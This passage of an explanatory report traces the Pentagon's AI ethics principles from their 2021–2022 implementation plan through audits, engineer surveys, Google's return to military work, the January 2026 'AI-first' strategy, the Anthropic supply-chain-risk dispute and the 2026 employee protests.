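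The department was slow to apply the principles. In a memo of 26 May 2021, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed all five, created a working council with members from across the department and gave it 150 days to produce a final plan. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the plan in June 2022, about eight months late and more than two years after the department had adopted the principles, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing 'responsible AI'* reported. The 47-page plan set goals and estimated timelines for areas such as testing, purchasing and training. It also expected officials in each part of the department to report how AI systems had failed as well as examples of good practice, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022).

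In January 2023 the department revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and added a requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with the principles and the 2022 plan. This requirement is the best answer to the charge that the principles had no force, because the directive is binding within the department, but the revised directive still did not ban any class of weapon.

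The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found large gaps in the rest of the department's AI policy. Of the nine Pentagon AI strategies and plans it examined, six fully addressed ethical values, but none fully addressed risk, and five did not address it at all. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also reported that the department's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones, which makes it harder for Congress to know where the principles ought to apply. The department later carried out six of GAO's seven recommendations. The seventh, to define responsibilities when different parts of the department work together on AI, was still open in August 2025.

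Purchasing was another weak point, because the Pentagon relies on contractors for much of its AI. In 2023 HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported GAO's finding that the department had not issued comprehensive guidance on acquiring AI.

Hicks defended the department's record in October 2024, saying it had "worked hard" to lead the world in responsible policies for military AI (Olay, 2024, *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use*). About two weeks later, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2024) reported that the department was late in formally defining the powers of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had absorbed the JAIC in 2022. A directive setting out those powers was due by June 2022 but was still a draft two years later, as was a broader instruction on AI policy. Officials blamed a shortage of staff and the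 number of offices they had to consult, and some said the delay had caused confusion about the new office's role.

These audits covered plans, inventories and the division of responsibilities, but did not assess whether any particular AI system met the five principles. The department had built a tool for that purpose, the Responsible AI Toolkit, which takes project teams through the principles and helps them find and correct problems. The office that produced it called it "a voluntary process". The revised directive applies only to weapons, so a team building software to analyse drone footage, as Maven's team did, could decide for itself whether to use the toolkit.

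## Did companies and workers come back, and did the principles last?

Most large technology companies never stopped working for the Pentagon, so it had few to win back. Google did return, but more because of money and competition than because of the principles. The principles are apparently still department policy in late 2026, but the Pentagon's current AI strategy omits them. The department also now rejects limits that suppliers try to set.

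### How wide the rift was

Between March and May 2020, soon after the Pentagon adopted its principles, researchers at CSET emailed a survey to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies. Only 160 replied. Of these, 38 per cent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*).

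Their willingness depended heavily on the work. The researchers described one of five imaginary contracts to each person and asked whether they would work on it. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent said yes, compared with 42 per cent of those asked about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle. Each contract went to only 19 to 27 people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was too large to be chance. Respondents who disliked a battlefield contract mostly said they would avoid working on it, and very few said they would resign or protest in public.

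Two-thirds of respondents were not at all familiar with the principles. The researchers offered a link to the text and asked whether its adoption changed people's willingness to work on the department's projects. Of the 72 who answered, over half said it made no difference, and nearly all the rest said they were now more willing. The principles might have won over a sizeable minority of engineers, but most had not heard of them. The response rate was 4 per cent, so the people who replied may have felt differently about the military from those who did not.

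RAND, a research institute, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021 and published it as *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. The 1,178 respondents were software engineers drawn from big Silicon Valley companies, defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, reported that at least a third of respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. But nearly 90 per cent of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. In a later comparison of the two surveys, CSET noted that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, but that they were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and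 non-battlefield uses.

RAND's response rate was even lower, at 1.1 per cent. RAND also surveyed people only once, months after the department had adopted the principles, so its results cannot show whether the principles changed anyone's mind. The results do suggest that telling Silicon Valley engineers more about how the Pentagon intended to use AI might have helped, and RAND proposed that the Pentagon explore doing so.

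Companies were more willing than their engineers to work with the military. For *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020), Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, a small non-profit run by tech workers, searched federal contract records from the start of 2016 to mid-2020. Lists of direct contracts miss much of the industry's government work because it passes through intermediaries. Google's work on Maven, for example, went through a contractor called ECS Federal. Poulson therefore checked thousands of subcontracts by hand and counted 6,860 for Microsoft, 477 for Amazon and 384 for Google. Of the best-known technology companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and law-enforcement contracts.

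These totals include work for police and diplomatic agencies, and more than nine in ten of the Microsoft subcontracts had nothing to do with cloud computing, so the totals are not a count of military AI projects. Acquisition Talk's *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?* (2020), a post on a defence purchasing blog, objected that the study "asked all the wrong questions", since it mainly showed whether companies had done business with the government. The objection is fair, because a company that sells Windows licences to the army may still have engineers who refuse to build targeting software. But Poulson was answering the claim that Silicon Valley had abandoned Washington, and his data are enough to refute it. In the Tech Workers Coalition's *The Tech Companies Building Weapons for War* (2020), he argued that the defence industry had used companies' dealings with China "as a cudgel"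 against any company that debated whether to build its weapons.

Nearly all of Poulson's records date from before February 2020, so they provide little evidence of the principles' effect. They do show that companies were already taking on more federal work before the principles were adopted. The South China Morning Post's *Tech giants like Google, Amazon made billions through US military contracts* described a report, based on Tech Inquiry's data, which found that Amazon signed nearly five times as many federal contracts and subcontracts in 2019 as in 2015, and Microsoft eight times as many. Microsoft bid for and won the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, even though some of its employees had published an open letter in 2018 asking it not to bid.

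### Google's return

Google was also returning to military work before the Pentagon had adopted any AI principles. "We're eager to do more," Kent Walker, a Google senior vice president, said at the November 2019 conference where he appeared with Shanahan. Breaking Defense reported that Walker called the withdrawal from Maven a decision about one contract and listed Google's existing work with the JAIC on cybersecurity, health care and business automation. Google was also seeking more of the security certifications that government work requires, though it still ruled out weapons. Walker and Shanahan agreed that the Board's text, then only days old, was a good starting point for cooperation. Their agreement is the best evidence that the principles helped, but the projects Walker listed were already under way.

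In May 2020, according to Poulson, Google's cloud business hired the Board's executive director, whose job had included managing the ethics review. The business then won a secure cloud contract from the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office.

Google's ban on weapons work lasted until 4 February 2025, when the company removed it from its AI principles along with the promise about surveillance. In an explanation quoted by Fortune (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". Defense One's *What Google’s return to defense AI means* quoted a person familiar with the decision, who said that the technology and the "business landscape" had changed completely since 2018 and it was time "to turn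 the page on Maven".

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that under the agreement the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that experts thought this wording did not legally bind the Pentagon. Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought the terms were more permissive than OpenAI's, though OpenAI had published only part of its contract. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, the Pentagon announced deals within days for the use of AI on classified networks with eight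 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

Money was an obvious reason to return. From 2018 to 2022, Microsoft won about $13.5 billion in contracts and Amazon $10.2 billion, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, won $4.3 billion, according to Tech Inquiry figures published by Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. Google also faced pressure from rivals, since OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted similar terms by the time it signed and would have gotten the work if it had refused.

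It is harder to tell how much competition with China mattered. Google cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI, and Pentagon officials had been making the same argument to engineers since 2018, but the argument also suited Google because it wanted the contracts. Politics had also changed. Defense One described Silicon Valley as much more open to military work than in 2018, and by April 2026 the Trump administration had punished one AI company for refusing its terms.

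The Pentagon's principles probably had little to do with the later decisions. They may have helped executives defend military work in 2019 and 2020. But Google cited competition and security as its reasons in 2025, and it signed the 2026 agreement three months after the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that left out the principles.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the strategy, a six-page memo (Department of War, 2026), on 9 January 2026, when the Trump administration was already calling the Department of Defense the Department of War. In it, he ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend).

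One paragraph is about "Responsible AI", the name under which the department had been putting its principles into practice since 2021. Its heading is "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and in it Hegseth gave the term a new meaning. The department must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He then gave three orders:

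- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the successor to the JAIC, had 90 days to set benchmarks for the objectivity of models, which would become a main criterion for buying them.
- The official in charge of purchasing had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.
- The AI office had to make sure that all the department's existing AI policy guidance "aligns with" the memo.

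Hegseth did not mention the five principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) took the contract wording to mean that AI would have to meet only the ordinary legal standard for the use of force, not a higher one requiring "meaningful human control". This probably overstates the change, because Directive 3000.09 never used that phrase and its requirement about human judgment still stands. The contract wording stops suppliers from forbidding lawful uses, but does not cancel the department's own rules.

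The department does not appear to have rescinded or replaced the principles as of early December 2026. In a 14 October report, GAO described Responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing its ethical principles. It listed the 2020 memo adopting the principles and the 2021 memo reaffirming them as part of the department's guidance, and named the AI office as the lead on Responsible AI and the principles.

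The principles have nevertheless become easier to set aside. The order to align existing guidance could lead officials to rewrite the documents that put the principles into practice. Hegseth also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute, and he named testing and certification among the areas where officials must clear away "blockers". Because the principles are policy, not law, the board could presumably waive procedures based on them, including the testing that the "reliable" principle calls for. The undersecretary for research and engineering runs the board. The AI office, which is responsible for the principles, has also reported to that undersecretary since August 2025, instead of to the deputy secretary.

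Compliance was already uneven. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO found that the AI office lacked both the staff it needed for Responsible AI and a clearly organised forum for resolving problems. Eisner (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials quoted by GAO said some weapons and other projects did not always adhere closely to the guidelines. The projects GAO surveyed included software for recognising targets.

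### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company had relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had attended one of the Board's roundtables on the principles in 2019. Hegseth gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses, and it refused.

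On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "supply chain risk". The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk covered by the law. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The technology trade group CCIA criticised the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s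 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the court had widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position.

The Pentagon had written its ethical principles partly to reassure suppliers, and it was now expelling a supplier over ethical limits. This was only a partial reversal, because the department had never offered companies control over how it used their technology. It wrote the principles for itself, kept the wording broad and decided what "appropriate" meant. Anthropic wanted limits in a contract, which the department could not have reinterpreted alone. The principles forbid neither of the two uses, so they could not have settled the argument.

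The department's bargaining position had changed most. In 2018 officials feared that the best engineers would stay away, but by 2026 several of Anthropic's competitors were ready to accept the department's terms. The products had changed too. Google had adapted software for one task on Maven, whereas a model such as Claude can do thousands, so a single clause in a supplier's usage policy could affect work across the whole department. Hegseth also had less patience with ethical objections than his predecessors, as the heading in his memo shows.

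The word "lawful" did not reassure critics, particularly about surveillance. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that the government can legally buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which would in practice be mass surveillance. Autonomous weapons were a more distant worry. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone, but feared the contracts would set a precedent for later systems.

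### The protests of 2026

When news of Google's classified deal leaked in April 2026, about 600 employees signed an open letter against it. By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, compared with more than 4,000 against Maven in 2018. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, said publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called its terms "shameful".

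The complaints were much like those of 2018. The DeepMind researcher said that Google had never clearly told employees it was negotiating the contract or had signed it, and that some did not know about the protest letter. People who had worked to improve Gemini could not see how the military would use it.

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon caused a bigger backlash. At least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Protest could still win concessions, at least when customers joined in, but OpenAI kept the contract.

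Resignations at Google continued into the autumn. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, used up her sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She had joined to work on AI for electricity grids. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that she objected to Google's work for both the Israeli and American militaries, and did not want to help build technology that made it easier "to escalate the brutality of war". Many other AI researchers resigned in 2026 because they feared that AI might turn against humanity, not in protest against military contracts.

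Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026. Laura Nolan, the engineer who left the company over Maven, blamed the change on layoffs and cost-cutting, which have made tech workers easier to replace and less willing to take risks. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and closed the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise. Employees had first heard of Maven through such a list. Her account is plausible, and the DeepMind researcher agreed that shrinking workforces had made protest harder, but both opposed the contract and neither spoke for Google's management.

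Refusing the Pentagon had also come to carry more serious consequences, and this is easier to document. In 2018 Google could let the Maven contract lapse and keep its other government work. By April 2026 its main competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the one company that had refused them was in court, trying to overturn an order that barred its products from the department's systems.
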